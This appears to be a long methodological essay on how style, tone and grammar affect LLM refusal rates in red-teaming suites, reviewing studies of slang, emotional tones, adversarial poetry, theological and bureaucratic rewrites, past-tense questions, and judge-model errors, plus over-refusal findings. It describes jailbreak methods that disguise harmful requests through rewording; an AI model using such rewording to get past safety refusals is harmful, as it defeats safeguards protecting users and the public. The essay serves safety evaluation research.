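# Measuring the range of style and tone in red-teaming datasets

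## What a red-teaming suite should cover

A red-teaming suite is a set of adversarial prompts that testers use to check whether an AI model behaves safely. They send the prompts to the model, grade its answers and count the harmful ones. The name comes from war games, in which a "red team" plays the enemy to expose a plan's weak points. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for simulated break-ins, and AI researchers later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some suites are fixed lists, such as AdvBench, a widely used 2023 collection of about 500 entries. Others consist of new prompts generated by a language model called an attacker model.

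Whoever writes the suite decides what the test can find. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, and 20 of them described the work as a search through a vast space of possible text. One wanted to cover "the whole space of possible queries". No suite comes near that, because a few hundred or a few thousand prompts are only a sample, and the results depend a good deal on which kinds of text that sample includes.

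### From a prompt to a safety claim

A test starts from a request, which is what a prompt asks for, regardless of its wording. The tester puts the request into a prompt, the model answers, and a judge labels the answer safe or harmful. Because there are thousands of answers to grade, the judge is usually a separate language model, called a judge model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts, or of requests, for which the model gives an answer that the judge labels harmful.

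The words "or of requests" hide a choice. Testers often try each request several times and count a success for the attacker if any one answer is harmful. If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

and a 1% chance per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) work out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. One of the models they tested was Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. Given 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording, it produced no harmful answer by the count of one of their judges, the language model Qwen3-30B. When they sent each request 100 times, still without changing a word, it produced at least one harmful answer to half of them.

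The choice of judge can change the figure even more. Nguyen and colleagues also translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and ran them on three models. The ASR was 96.0% under a crude rule that counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% with Qwen3-30B as the judge. For one of the models, Vicuna-7B, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Unusual wording can lead to unusual answers, which judges assess poorly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit against 6,442 human-verified samples, found that judge models were on average only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests.

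Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic for a single try per request. Let α be the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The ASR to expect is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

For a perfectly safe model, α is zero and the measured ASR equals the judge's false-alarm rate. The opposite error is worse for anyone studying style. If a judge misses harmful answers written in verse, for example, a suite of prompts that elicit verse will make any model look safe.

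Developers base public statements on such rates. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's training to refuse) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), part of the evidence comes from a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports single-message tests across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful prompts without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and to 99.53% with the one used on the consumer site claude.ai. The rate of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks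 harmful, was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it. Anthropic tested ambiguous contexts and long conversations separately. The card describes the single-message set by kind of harm and by language, but does not break the results down by register or tone.

### Harm category, tactic, style, tone and context

Red-teaming suites usually group prompts by harm category, the kind of damage a request could lead to, such as fraud or violence. Two prompts in the same category can still differ greatly in style, tone and context. Style is how the request is worded, including its register, grammar, genre, dialect and formatting. Tone is the attitude or emotion it expresses, such as fear, courtesy or hostility. Context is the situation the prompt states or implies, including who is asking and why.

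A harmless request shows the difference. Suppose somebody wants to know how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge.

| Wording | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| "State how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge." | Nothing: a plain command, the baseline |
| "hey so how long's cooked rice good for in the fridge??" | Style |
| "I'm terrified of getting this wrong. How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" | Tone |
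| "I cook for a nursing home. How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" | Context |

All four prompts are about food safety, so a suite sorted by category would group them together and might well keep only one.

An attack tactic is a method someone chooses to get past a refusal, such as putting the request into a cipher or spreading it over several messages. The rice question has no row for tactic because there is no refusal to get past. In practice, tactic and style overlap. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) groups 20 "linguistic mutations" under one heading, ranging from slang and misspellings through persuasion techniques to ciphers and translation. Slang is a style when a teenager normally writes that way and a tactic when someone switches to it after a refusal. The two prompts may be identical, though models receive them at very different rates.

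### Every category, one voice

*SORRY-Bench* is also the clearest case of a suite that covers harm categories evenly but does not vary the form of its requests. Xie and colleagues found that ten earlier datasets were badly unbalanced, with self-harm requests less than a third as common as requests about fraud. They drew up 44 harm categories and collected ten requests for each, but deliberately wrote all 440 as commands.

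The base prompts are all worded as commands for a sound reason, since keeping the wording constant allows the 20 mutations to vary it deliberately. The mutations add another 8,800 prompts, and fulfilment rates differed markedly from one mutation to another. But a tester who uses only the base set tests only one style. Counting the command as a form alongside the 20 mutations, there are 44 × 21 = 924 combinations of category and form, and the base set covers 44 of them, under 5%. Even the full set applies only one mutation at a time, so no prompt combines slang with persuasion, or misspellings with a second language.

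Most early benchmarks, including AdvBench, contain only commands. In interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one participant complained that some AdvBench prompts differ only superficially. Researchers who reuse a dataset also tend to adopt its idea of diversity. Another participant, for example, thought a dataset was representative because it had samples from every category of a published taxonomy. *SSP-Bench* (2026) still keeps its safety prompts short and direct, on the ground that real users write concisely. That may be true of most users most of the time, but it is a poor guide to what a determined minority will try.

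A suite written in one voice can still tell a weak model from a strong one, but it is of little use for assessing the strong ones. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-7B-Chat answered AdvBench's direct requests safely in 54.8% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 99.0%, Llama-2-7B-Chat in 99.8% and Qwen-7B-Chat in 100%. These are small open models, none near the current frontier. A score of 100% on such a list means that the model refuses blunt commands, but it is almost no evidence of how the model handles requests in any other form.

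The category labels also need checking, because a category can be full of prompts that don't belong in it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a suite of 160 supposedly harmful prompts by Chu and colleagues, which had ten prompts for each of 16 types of policy violation. Of the ten on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were plainly acceptable.

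### Diversity, coverage and fidelity

Diversity is how much the prompts in a suite differ from one another. Coverage is how much of a stated space of possible inputs the suite reaches. Fidelity is how closely its prompts resemble what real users or attackers write. A suite can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. If the stated space consists of four styles: commands, questions, slang and formal letters, then a suite of 400 commands on 400 unrelated subjects is very diverse in topic but covers only a quarter of the space. Four prompts that put the same request into each of the four styles cover the whole space but have no diversity of topic. And 400 messages drawn at random from a chat log would have high fidelity but might not include any formal letters.

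Measures of diversity often use embeddings. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts get similar numbers. Software can then measure the distance between the embeddings of two prompts, or group prompts with similar embeddings into clusters and count the clusters.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each of the three ideas, and the scores depend heavily on the definitions. It measures diversity by taking up to 1,000 successful prompts under each safety policy and clustering their embeddings to count distinct topics. Prompts on a thousand topics, all written in the same voice, would therefore score near the top. It measures coverage on a grid of 112 cells, 14 policies by eight languages, and counts a cell as covered when the attacker model finds more than 1,000 distinct successful prompts in 10,000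 attempts. Coverage therefore depends on the model under test, and if no attack succeeds, it is zero however widely the attacker searched. This is a reasonable way to compare attackers on the same model, but judging how much confidence to place in finding no failures requires a count of everything the testers tried, including the prompts that didn't work.

Hu and colleagues measure the fidelity of generated prompts using perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. They train a small model, GPT-2, on real user prompts and divide its perplexity on those prompts by its perplexity on the generated ones. Gibberish scores low, as it should, but very bland prompts could score higher than real ones because the measure depends only on how predictable the prompts are.

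With a fixed computing budget, a suite can't maximize all three aims at once. An attacker model that reuses a few reliable tricks fills more cells, but its prompts are less varied. Pushing it toward more variety leads to phrases that no user would write. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for unknown risks, diversity when collecting prompts for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often a live product breaks its rules.

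A large suite can still cover a narrow range. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) examines benchmarks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and describes attacks by nine yes-or-no properties. Large benchmarks often concentrate on a narrow set of those properties. The nine properties allow 2^9 = 512 combinations, too many to test exhaustively, so the paper analyzes pairs of properties, of which there are only 36. Together, the benchmarks cover most of the individual properties but leave many combinations of the rarer ones untested. Style, tone and context each have far more than two values, so their combinations also multiply quickly.

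### Where style shades into meaning

Researchers measure the effect of form with paired rewrites, which reword a request but are meant to keep its meaning. If the model refuses one wording and answers the other, they attribute the difference to form. This assumes that both wordings mean the same thing, which is reasonable for misspellings but less certain for changes in tone.

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, added a first-person statement of distress before each of 512 harmful and harmless requests from four existing test sets, leaving the requests unchanged. Human annotators and GPT-4o reviewed a sample to confirm that the aim and the risk label had not changed. With the distress added, the share of harmless requests that got no substantive answer rose from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B, and from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance with the harmful requests stayed near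 zero. In the paper's example, the model offers reassurance but doesn't answer the question.

Miao and colleagues treat this as over-refusal, which seems right for most of the requests, because a frightened person needs the answer at least as much as a calm one. But a frightened tone is also evidence about the asker. A question about the safe dose of a sleeping pill may mean something different from someone who has just written that they are in despair than from a pharmacy student. OpenAI deliberately tests for this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is clear only from the whole conversation, and the testers want the model's answer to change in response.

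A difference in refusals between two wordings is not necessarily a fault, so someone has to decide beforehand which changes of wording should not affect the answer. Bad spelling surely should make no difference. Distress should not change the answer to the rice question, but perhaps it should for the sleeping pill. A stated profession is harder to judge, because it may be a good reason to answer but the model cannot check it.

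### Coverage for which claim

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate (ASR) is an estimate, and that what it estimates is undefined until the testers specify a threat model. They define a threat model as a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests that the suite samples, and the conditions under which the attacker works. It makes sense to specify a distribution of wordings as well, since a model that refuses every request in one style may not refuse them all in another.

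How much of that space a suite must cover depends on what its users want to conclude. One bad answer is enough to show that a model can fail, so coverage hardly matters for that purpose. To estimate how often a product gives harmful answers, testers need prompts in the proportions in which people send them. OpenAI built one of its main test sets from real conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The claim that no ordinary way of asking gets past a model is much stronger. To support it, testers must include every style in the stated range, even rare ones, because an attacker can pick a rare style that works. Judging whether a suite is broad enough therefore requires knowing which space it is meant to cover, how coverage was measured, and which claim it is meant to support.

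## How tone and literary form change refusal rates

The number of styles a suite needs depends on how much style changes a model's answers. Researchers measure this by rewriting a request in another style and sending both versions to the same model under the same settings. Since 2024, several groups have run this experiment with slang, emotional tones, verse and scholarly prose. They report changes ranging from zero to more than 60 percentage points, and part of that range comes from differences in how they rewrote requests and counted successes.

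### The paired-rewrite experiment

Every request produces two results, one for each wording. A model may refuse both versions or answer both, and such pairs reveal nothing about wording. The useful pairs are the ones where it answers only one version. If it answers b requests only in the new wording and c requests only in the original, then across n requests the ASR changes by

(b − c) / n

Suppose that we reword 100 requests, and the model then answers 12 it had refused and refuses 9 it had answered. The attack success rate (ASR) rises by 3 points, although the model treated 21 requests differently. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, checks whether the counts of 12 and 9 differ by more than chance would explain if changes in either direction were equally likely. This difference is far from statistically significant.

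The two versions also have to make the same request, which is hard to guarantee. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested rewrites of 116 prompts on eight models. Turning a request for help into a question about whether the act was acceptable raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. The models still recognized at least 94% of the rewritten prompts as misconduct, so the topic remained clear. But the rewritten prompts asked for an opinion instead of help, so the rise in refusals reflects a change in the request.

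Tone brings a smaller complication, because an emotional sentence also makes the prompt longer. Miao and colleagues found that distressed openings made models refuse more harmless requests than calm openings of similar structure, which they used to isolate the effect of emotion. For harmful requests, they found no consistent shift in either direction. Their appendix treats refusal as a score that crosses a threshold. Distress moves the score somewhat, which can change the outcome for a request near the threshold but not for a plainly harmful request far beyond it. If that is right, the measured effect of tone depends on which requests are in the test suite, and a suite of blatantly harmful requests will make tone look unimportant.

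Some rewrites have no detectable effect. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 100 requests in two versions that differed only in who would benefit, running each version four times on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model refused 74.8% of the versions that helped others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −10.7 to +6.8 points, so the experiment rules out a very large effect but could easily have missed one of five points.

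### Slang, technical terms and ciphers in 2024

*SORRY-Bench* made the first broad comparison of this kind. Xie and colleagues ran its 440 requests and 20 mutations on eight models, from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, and compared how often each model fulfilled the requests.

The everyday variations had modest and inconsistent effects. Misspellings changed the fulfilment rate by −2 to +12 points, slang by −11 to +12, and uncommon dialects by −4 to +14. Slang and dialect raised GPT-4o's rate the most, by 12 and 14 points from a base of 30%. Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, because a rate near 30% measured on 440 answers has a standard error of about two points. Technical vocabulary, however, raised the rate on all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Phrasing the request as a question usually lowered the rate slightly.

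Persuasion techniques had much larger effects. They raised fulfilment in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and technique, by as much as 67 points on Gemma-7B. However, a persuasive prompt adds an argument or a claim to authority, so it changes the context as well as the style. The figures also understate the effect on permissive models. Mistral-7B already fulfilled 67% of the plain requests, so its rate could rise by at most 33 points.

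Ciphers, by contrast, lowered attack success rates (ASR) in 30 of 32 combinations. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 67% to roughly zero. Most of the models could not read the encoded requests and produced nonsense, which Xie and colleagues counted as refusal. GPT-4o could read more of them, and its rate rose by 12 and 16 points on two of the four encodings. A low ASR in an unfamiliar form can therefore reflect a failure to understand the request rather than better safety, and the protection may disappear when a more capable model is used.

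### Eleven tones

Panda and Rai (2025) ran the broadest test of emotional tone in *Say It Differently*. They sampled 156 prompts from MultiJail, 156 from JailbreakHub and 200 from HarmBench, three existing collections of harmful prompts, and put each into 11 tones: angry, curious, desperate, fearful, flattering, compassionate, passive-aggressive, polite, sad, scolding and threatening. They made one set of versions by inserting each request into a fixed template for the tone, and another by having GPT-4.1 rewrite the request freely. They sent everything to 16 models, from the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B to GPT-4o mini and Grok 4, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero. GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

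The paper's abstract reports that the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points. The largest rise was for Llama-3.2-3B on HarmBench, from 7.0% with the original wording to 64.5% with the free rewrites. Averaged over the 16 models, the HarmBench rate was 10.4% for the originals, 19.8% for the templates and 36.1% for the free rewrites. The paper also gives a separate rate for each tone, and those rates are far lower.

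| Source of prompts | Original wording | Single tones, lowest to highest | Free rewrites, all tones together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 4.9% | 2.6% to 6.9% | 28.8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32.1% | 9.7% to 12.8% | 48.7% |
| HarmBench | 10.4% | 2.3% to 13.8% | 36.1% |

The two right-hand columns cannot be measuring the same thing, because the average over tones on HarmBench cannot be 36.1% if no tone succeeds more than 13.8% of the time. The combined figures probably count a request as broken when any of its 11 versions gets an unsafe answer. Panda and Rai define the ASR as unsafe responses divided by prompts, but they also write that the rises show "at least one linguistic style can reliably bypass safety mechanisms". All 32 of the published HarmBench rates for styled prompts end in .0 or .5, as they must if the denominator is the 200 requests. If the denominator were 2,200 prompts (11 versions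 of each request), the rates could end in almost any digit. The 36.1% also lies between the rate for the best single tone, 13.8%, and the sum of all 11 rates, 81.0%, as an any-of-eleven rate must.

So the original wording had one chance to succeed and the styled wording had eleven. The average single-tone rate on HarmBench is 7.4%. If every tone succeeded at exactly that rate and the results were independent, the share of requests broken at least once would be

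1 − (1 − 0.074)^11 ≈ 57%

without any tone being more effective than another, or than plain wording with the same 7.4% rate. The measured 36.1% is lower because the same weak requests tend to fail repeatedly. An any-of-eleven rate is a perfectly sensible answer to the question of what a patient attacker could achieve. It is just not comparable with a single try.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unchanged request as many tries as the attack gets. But at temperature zero, repeating a prompt mostly repeats the answer, so a fair baseline here would be 11 paraphrases in a neutral tone. Panda and Rai did something close to this when they tested a defence in which GPT-4.1 rewrites each styled prompt neutrally before the model sees it. The average attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 36.1% to 11.0%. They don't say whether they neutralized all 11 versions of each request and again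 counted any success. If they did, tone accounts for most of the rise. If they neutralized only one version per request, the comparison is still unfair because the styled prompts got 11 tries and the neutral prompt got one.

The defence also removes more than tone. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild, the neutralized prompts averaged 5.7%, against 32.1% for the originals. Prompts rewritten in each of the tones also scored below the originals. Presumably many of the originals already contained a working attack, and rewriting them broke it. The sample rewrites in the paper's appendix also sometimes drop part of the request, so the instruction to keep the meaning did not always work.

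Comparisons between tones are more reliable, because each tone had the same number of tries. On HarmBench, friendly or vulnerable tones succeeded most often, with curious prompts at 13.8%, fearful ones at 13.2% and compassionate ones at 12.2%. Angry prompts succeeded 4.4% of the time, and threatening, scolding and passive-aggressive ones all stayed below 3%. The highest rate was six times the lowest, and hostility seems to make these models more careful. However, the best tone raised the success rate by only 3.4 percentage points over the original wording.

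The curious prompts and the original wording produced only partly overlapping sets of failures. Of the 13.8% for curious prompts, 9.0 points were unsafe answers that the original wording had not produced, and the remaining 4.8 points overlap with the originals' 10.4%. If both tables cover the same runs, the curious prompts missed about 5.6 points of failures that the original wording had found. A suite that replaced its plain commands with curious questions would then miss more than half of the failures the commands had found, so new tones belong alongside the plain wording.

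### Verse

Verse produced a much larger effect with one try per version. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 20 hand-written poems in English and Italian on 25 models and got unsafe answers 62% of the time. For a paired comparison, they took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into verse. The attack success rate (ASR) was 8.08% in prose and 43.07% in verse. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and results varied greatly by developer.

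| Provider | Prose | Verse | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | +62.1 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | +56.9 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | +55.9 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | +48.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | +46.1 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | +38.2 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | +23.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | +6.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | +3.1 |

The subject of the request mattered less than the provider. Across the benchmark's 12 hazard categories, the rise ranged from 24.64 points for sexual content to 44.71 for privacy. Qwen's and Moonshot's rates were not very far from Anthropic's in prose but were ten or more times as high in verse. Someone choosing between these models on the prose results alone would have had almost no indication of the difference in verse.

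The paper's text overstates the results in several places, and its tables are more reliable. For the hand-written poems, the table gives an ASR of 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the text gives a range of 45% to 55% for the Claude models. Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.60% of the 1,200 machine-written poems and 2.27% of the prose prompts, although the text describes the weakness as affecting every model. The abstract's claim of rates up to 18 times higher fits only Qwen3-Max, which went from 2.93% to 55.44%, while the overall rate for poems was a little over five times the rate for prose.

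Bisconti and colleagues found that smaller models from the same company often resisted verse better. Unsafe responses rose from 0.82% in prose to 1.47% in verse for GPT-5 nano, and from 1.10% to 6.14% for the full GPT-5. They suggest that a small model may fail to understand the request in the poem, as with the ciphers. This cannot be the main explanation for the differences between companies, where training seems to matter more than the ability to read poetry. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached 64.77% in verse, while Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in the test, reached only 5.45%.

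Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, objects that the study treats "poetry" as one thing. The study did not vary metre, rhyme, line breaks or metaphor separately, so it cannot show which of them had the effect, or whether any sufficiently strange text would have worked as well. Queiroz also points to circularity, because language models both wrote the poems and judged the answers. DeepSeek-R1 did both and was also one of the 25 models tested. These are fair objections to the explanation, but they weaken less the finding that the rewritten prompts, whatever had changed in them, got many more unsafe answers.

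### Tales, theology and bureaucratic prose

The same laboratory later wrote 40 science-fiction stories and tested them on 26 models (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026). *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* reports an average ASR of 71.3%, ranging from 33% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-Max and Llama 4 Scout. The prompts add a fictional frame and a literary-analysis task to the change of style, and the results include no plain version of the same 40 requests. The 71.3% is therefore evidence that the combination works, but it does not measure the effect of style alone.

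Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, brought back the comparison with plain wording. They again started with AILuminate prompts and rewrote them using five methods: folktale analysis, bureaucratic language, textual interpretation, scholastic theology and stream of consciousness. Across 31 models, the newest from early 2026, the original prompts had an ASR of 3.84%. The rewritten prompts had a headline ASR of 55.75%, the average of the models' individual rates. Pooling all the answers gives 55.14%.

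Attack success rates varied considerably by method, from 36.83% for stream of consciousness to 64.68% for scholastic theology. By model, they ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 15.6% and GPT-5.4 at 30.2%. None of these literary tests includes the flagship models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the rates should not be read as describing current products.

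A few models appear in both the verse study and the humanities benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0.60% in verse and 25.5% on the humanities prompts, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had 8.94% and 55.6%. A tester who had added only poetry to a suite would have wrongly concluded that these models handle literary language well. The two studies used different judges, and the humanities prompts add an analytical task, so style doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, resistance to one unusual form is weak evidence of resistance to another.

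### Restyled or hidden?

The main objection to the literary studies is that a rewrite may conceal the request as well as change its style. A model may fail to recognize a request buried in metaphor, or it may recognize the request and answer because it rhymes. The first failure calls for better comprehension and the second for refusals that generalize better. Both are dangerous if the model then supplies the harmful content, but only the second shows that style by itself changes refusals.

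Bisconti and colleagues say that verse changes the surface of a request but keeps its intent, with some unavoidable drift in meaning. They checked that each poem stayed in the same hazard category and discarded fewer than 1%. This is a loose test, because the misconduct prompts stayed recognizable as misconduct even though the request changed from one for help to one for an opinion. Galisai and colleagues openly describe their methods as both "stylistic obfuscation and goal concealment".

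The strongest evidence for the objection comes from the laboratory's own paper, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,200 AILuminate prompts that DeepSeek-R1 had turned into verse. Its appendix prints the rewriting instructions, which include an explicit direction to mask the original request. The earlier study used the same benchmark and rewriter, so its poems probably came from these instructions or very similar ones. If so, the 35-point rise combines the effects of verse and deliberate disguise, and reanalysing the two totals cannot separate them.

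Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to separate the effects of individual poetic devices in an experiment on the open model Qwen3-14B. Its attack success rate was 10.44% in prose and 46.92% in verse, close to the averages for the 25 models. They took 30 pairs of prose and verse prompts and either removed one device at a time from the poems or added it to the prose. On average, changing a single device reversed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing rhyme, for instance, turned 5 of 30 successful poems into refusals, and adding rhyme turned 7 of 30 refused prose prompts into successes.

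When they looked at those seven prompts, they traced the difference to word choice rather than rhyme, because making the lines rhyme had forced the writer to replace explicit harmful words with synonyms. Moving the explicit words from the prose into the poems changed the verdicts, but substituting moderately neutral terms did not. They conclude that no poetic device is necessary or sufficient, and that success comes from an accumulation of irregular wording together with the loss of the words that usually trigger a refusal. Much of what looked like a poetry effect may therefore be a vocabulary effect, and prose with the same substitutions might do nearly as well.

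Thirty pairs tested on one model are not enough to determine how much vocabulary and form each contribute. A follow-up experiment could write each request in four versions, using explicit or indirect vocabulary in either prose or verse. The difference in refusal rate between prose and verse at the same level of explicitness would then be the effect of form. Readers who have not seen the original could also try to identify the request in each version. If they cannot, the rewrite has hidden the request, and the result belongs in a test of obfuscation.

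The paper's other experiment examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. Sorokoletova and colleagues summarized Qwen3-14B's attention patterns for each prompt in 72 numbers and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers told verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either form, they predicted whether the answer would be safe with only about 66% accuracy, where guessing would give 50% or slightly more. Qwen3-14B therefore distinguishes verse from prose, so a failure to detect the form does not explain the successful attacks.

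This result is modest because a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses to decide whether to refuse. Attention to punctuation was among the strongest signals of prose, and punctuation and line breaks would separate the two forms even if the model processed them no differently at a deeper level. The weak prediction of safety suggests that refusal depends mostly on parts of the model that the experiment did not examine, as the paper acknowledges.

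### When the judge misreads the answer

Xie and colleagues found replies to mutated prompts harder to judge than replies to plain requests. After a persuasive prompt, for example, some models produced a bulleted list that looked helpful but did not accomplish the task. To cover such cases, they labelled by hand 3,520 replies to mutated prompts and 3,520 replies to plain requests. They compared automatic judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with people and 0 for chance agreement. A search for refusal phrases scored 0.37. Mistral-7B scored 0.54 before training on some of the human labels and 0.81 afterward.

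Whether an attack succeeded is especially hard to judge when the request is framed as fiction. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that sets the request inside a science-fiction story, using 50 requests and three small models. A search for refusal phrases counted 66.0% of attempts as successful, the language model Qwen3-30B counted 37.3%, and a classifier trained on human preferences counted none. The researchers had no human labels to show which was closest, but a tester who used only the classifier would have reported that fiction has no effect.

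The emotional tone of an answer also affects its score. In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked three models to rate ordinary answers to 150 questions from 1 to 10. The models then rated versions rewritten in an emotional tone but meant to keep the same information. A fearful tone lowered the average rating by 0.44 points with Llama 2-7B as the judge, 0.86 with Vicuna-7B and 1.95 with Qwen3-8B. Sad, angry and cheerful versions also received lower average ratings from all three judges.

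These were ratings of quality, not verdicts on harm, so they do not give an error rate for any safety test. They matter because some safety judges use a similar scale. The Qwen3-30B judge followed published criteria called StrongREJECT, which rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) an answer is, each from 1 to 5. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

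and Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success for the attacker. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for conviction scores 0.625 and counts as harmful. If a frightened tone costs it one point for conviction, it scores 0.5 and counts as safe, with the same harmful information in it. A model that answers fearful prompts fearfully could look safer than it is.

A judge model's false alarms add up when a request gets many tries. Panda and Rai compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with human labels on 400 answers and found that it missed unsafe answers in 6.0% of cases and wrongly flagged safe ones in 1.5%. If it wrongly flagged 1.5% of safe answers, independently each time, then 11 safe answers to the same request would produce at least one false alarm about 15% of the time. All 400 answers came from prompts in their original wording, so the comparison didn't test how GPT-4.1 judges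 replies to fearful or flattering prompts. Judge errors could easily produce a three-point difference between a tone and the original.

The rise for verse is too large for the judges' false alarms to explain. If the true rate of harmful answers had stayed at 8.08% and the judges had caught every one, they would have had to flag about 38% of the harmless answers to poems to report 43.07%. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between their three judges and human labels on 600 answers, which would hardly be possible with so many false alarms. But for Anthropic's models, a false-alarm rate of about 3% would produce the entire rise, so it is uncertain whether verse affected them as a group.

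The humanities benchmark lies in between. Galisai and colleagues told their judges to mark an answer as unsafe when in doubt, and the printed judging prompt includes the model's answer but not the request. Both choices probably inflate the unsafe rate more for rewritten prompts than for plain ones, because an abstract commentary on a story or a theological dispute leaves more room for doubt than a flat refusal. But they could explain the whole rise only if the judges had flagged more than half of all harmless answers. The practical solution is to have people label a sample of answers in each style and estimate the judge's errors for each style separately, since a judge that is accurate on plain prose may not be accurate on other styles.

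## How grammatical form changes refusal rates

Changing a request's grammar can leave most of its words the same. This makes it easier to tell what a model is reacting to than rewriting the request in verse, which changes vocabulary, rhythm and genre at once. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, turned 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, to 57% of the past-tense questions on the first try, and to 88% when each request got 20 tries. With Llama-3 70B as the judge, the 88% falls to 65%.

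These rewrites turned what were mostly present-tense commands into past-tense questions, so they changed two things at once. Tense clearly mattered. With 20 tries, past-tense questions succeeded on 53% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and questions about the future on only 5%, though they succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o. But the experiment could not show how much of the rise in success came from asking a question. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary one grammatical property at a time, as *The language of prompting* (2023) did for ordinary tasks and *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) did for refusals.

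### Eight forms of one request

Klerings and colleagues started from the same 100 harmful requests and added 100 harmless ones that resemble them. All 200 were commands, and the language model Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each in seven other forms. The table illustrates these forms with a question about rice. Its two right-hand columns give results for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, with one answer per prompt.

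| Form | Harmless illustration | Harmful requests answered, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command (imperative) | "Explain how to store cooked rice." | 0 | 25 |
| Statement | "I want to know how to store cooked rice." | 2 | 30 |
| Present-tense question | "How do people store cooked rice?" | 11 | 16 |
| Past-tense question | "How did people store cooked rice?" | 17 | 17 |
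| Future-tense question | "How will people store cooked rice?" | 12 | 16 |
| Passive question | "How is cooked rice stored?" | 10 | 8 |
| Nominalized (a noun replaces the verb) | "Instructions for the storage of cooked rice." | 21 | 13 |
| Conditional | "If someone had cooked rice left over, how would they store it?" | 24 | 8 |

The main experiment used 16 larger open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and collected ten answers to every prompt. A request counted as a successful attack if any of the ten answers was harmful. Commands also got ten tries, so the comparison is fair. The attack success rate (ASR) for the worst form was higher than the rate for commands by 15 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B, the smallest gap, and by 71 points on Apertus 8B, the largest.

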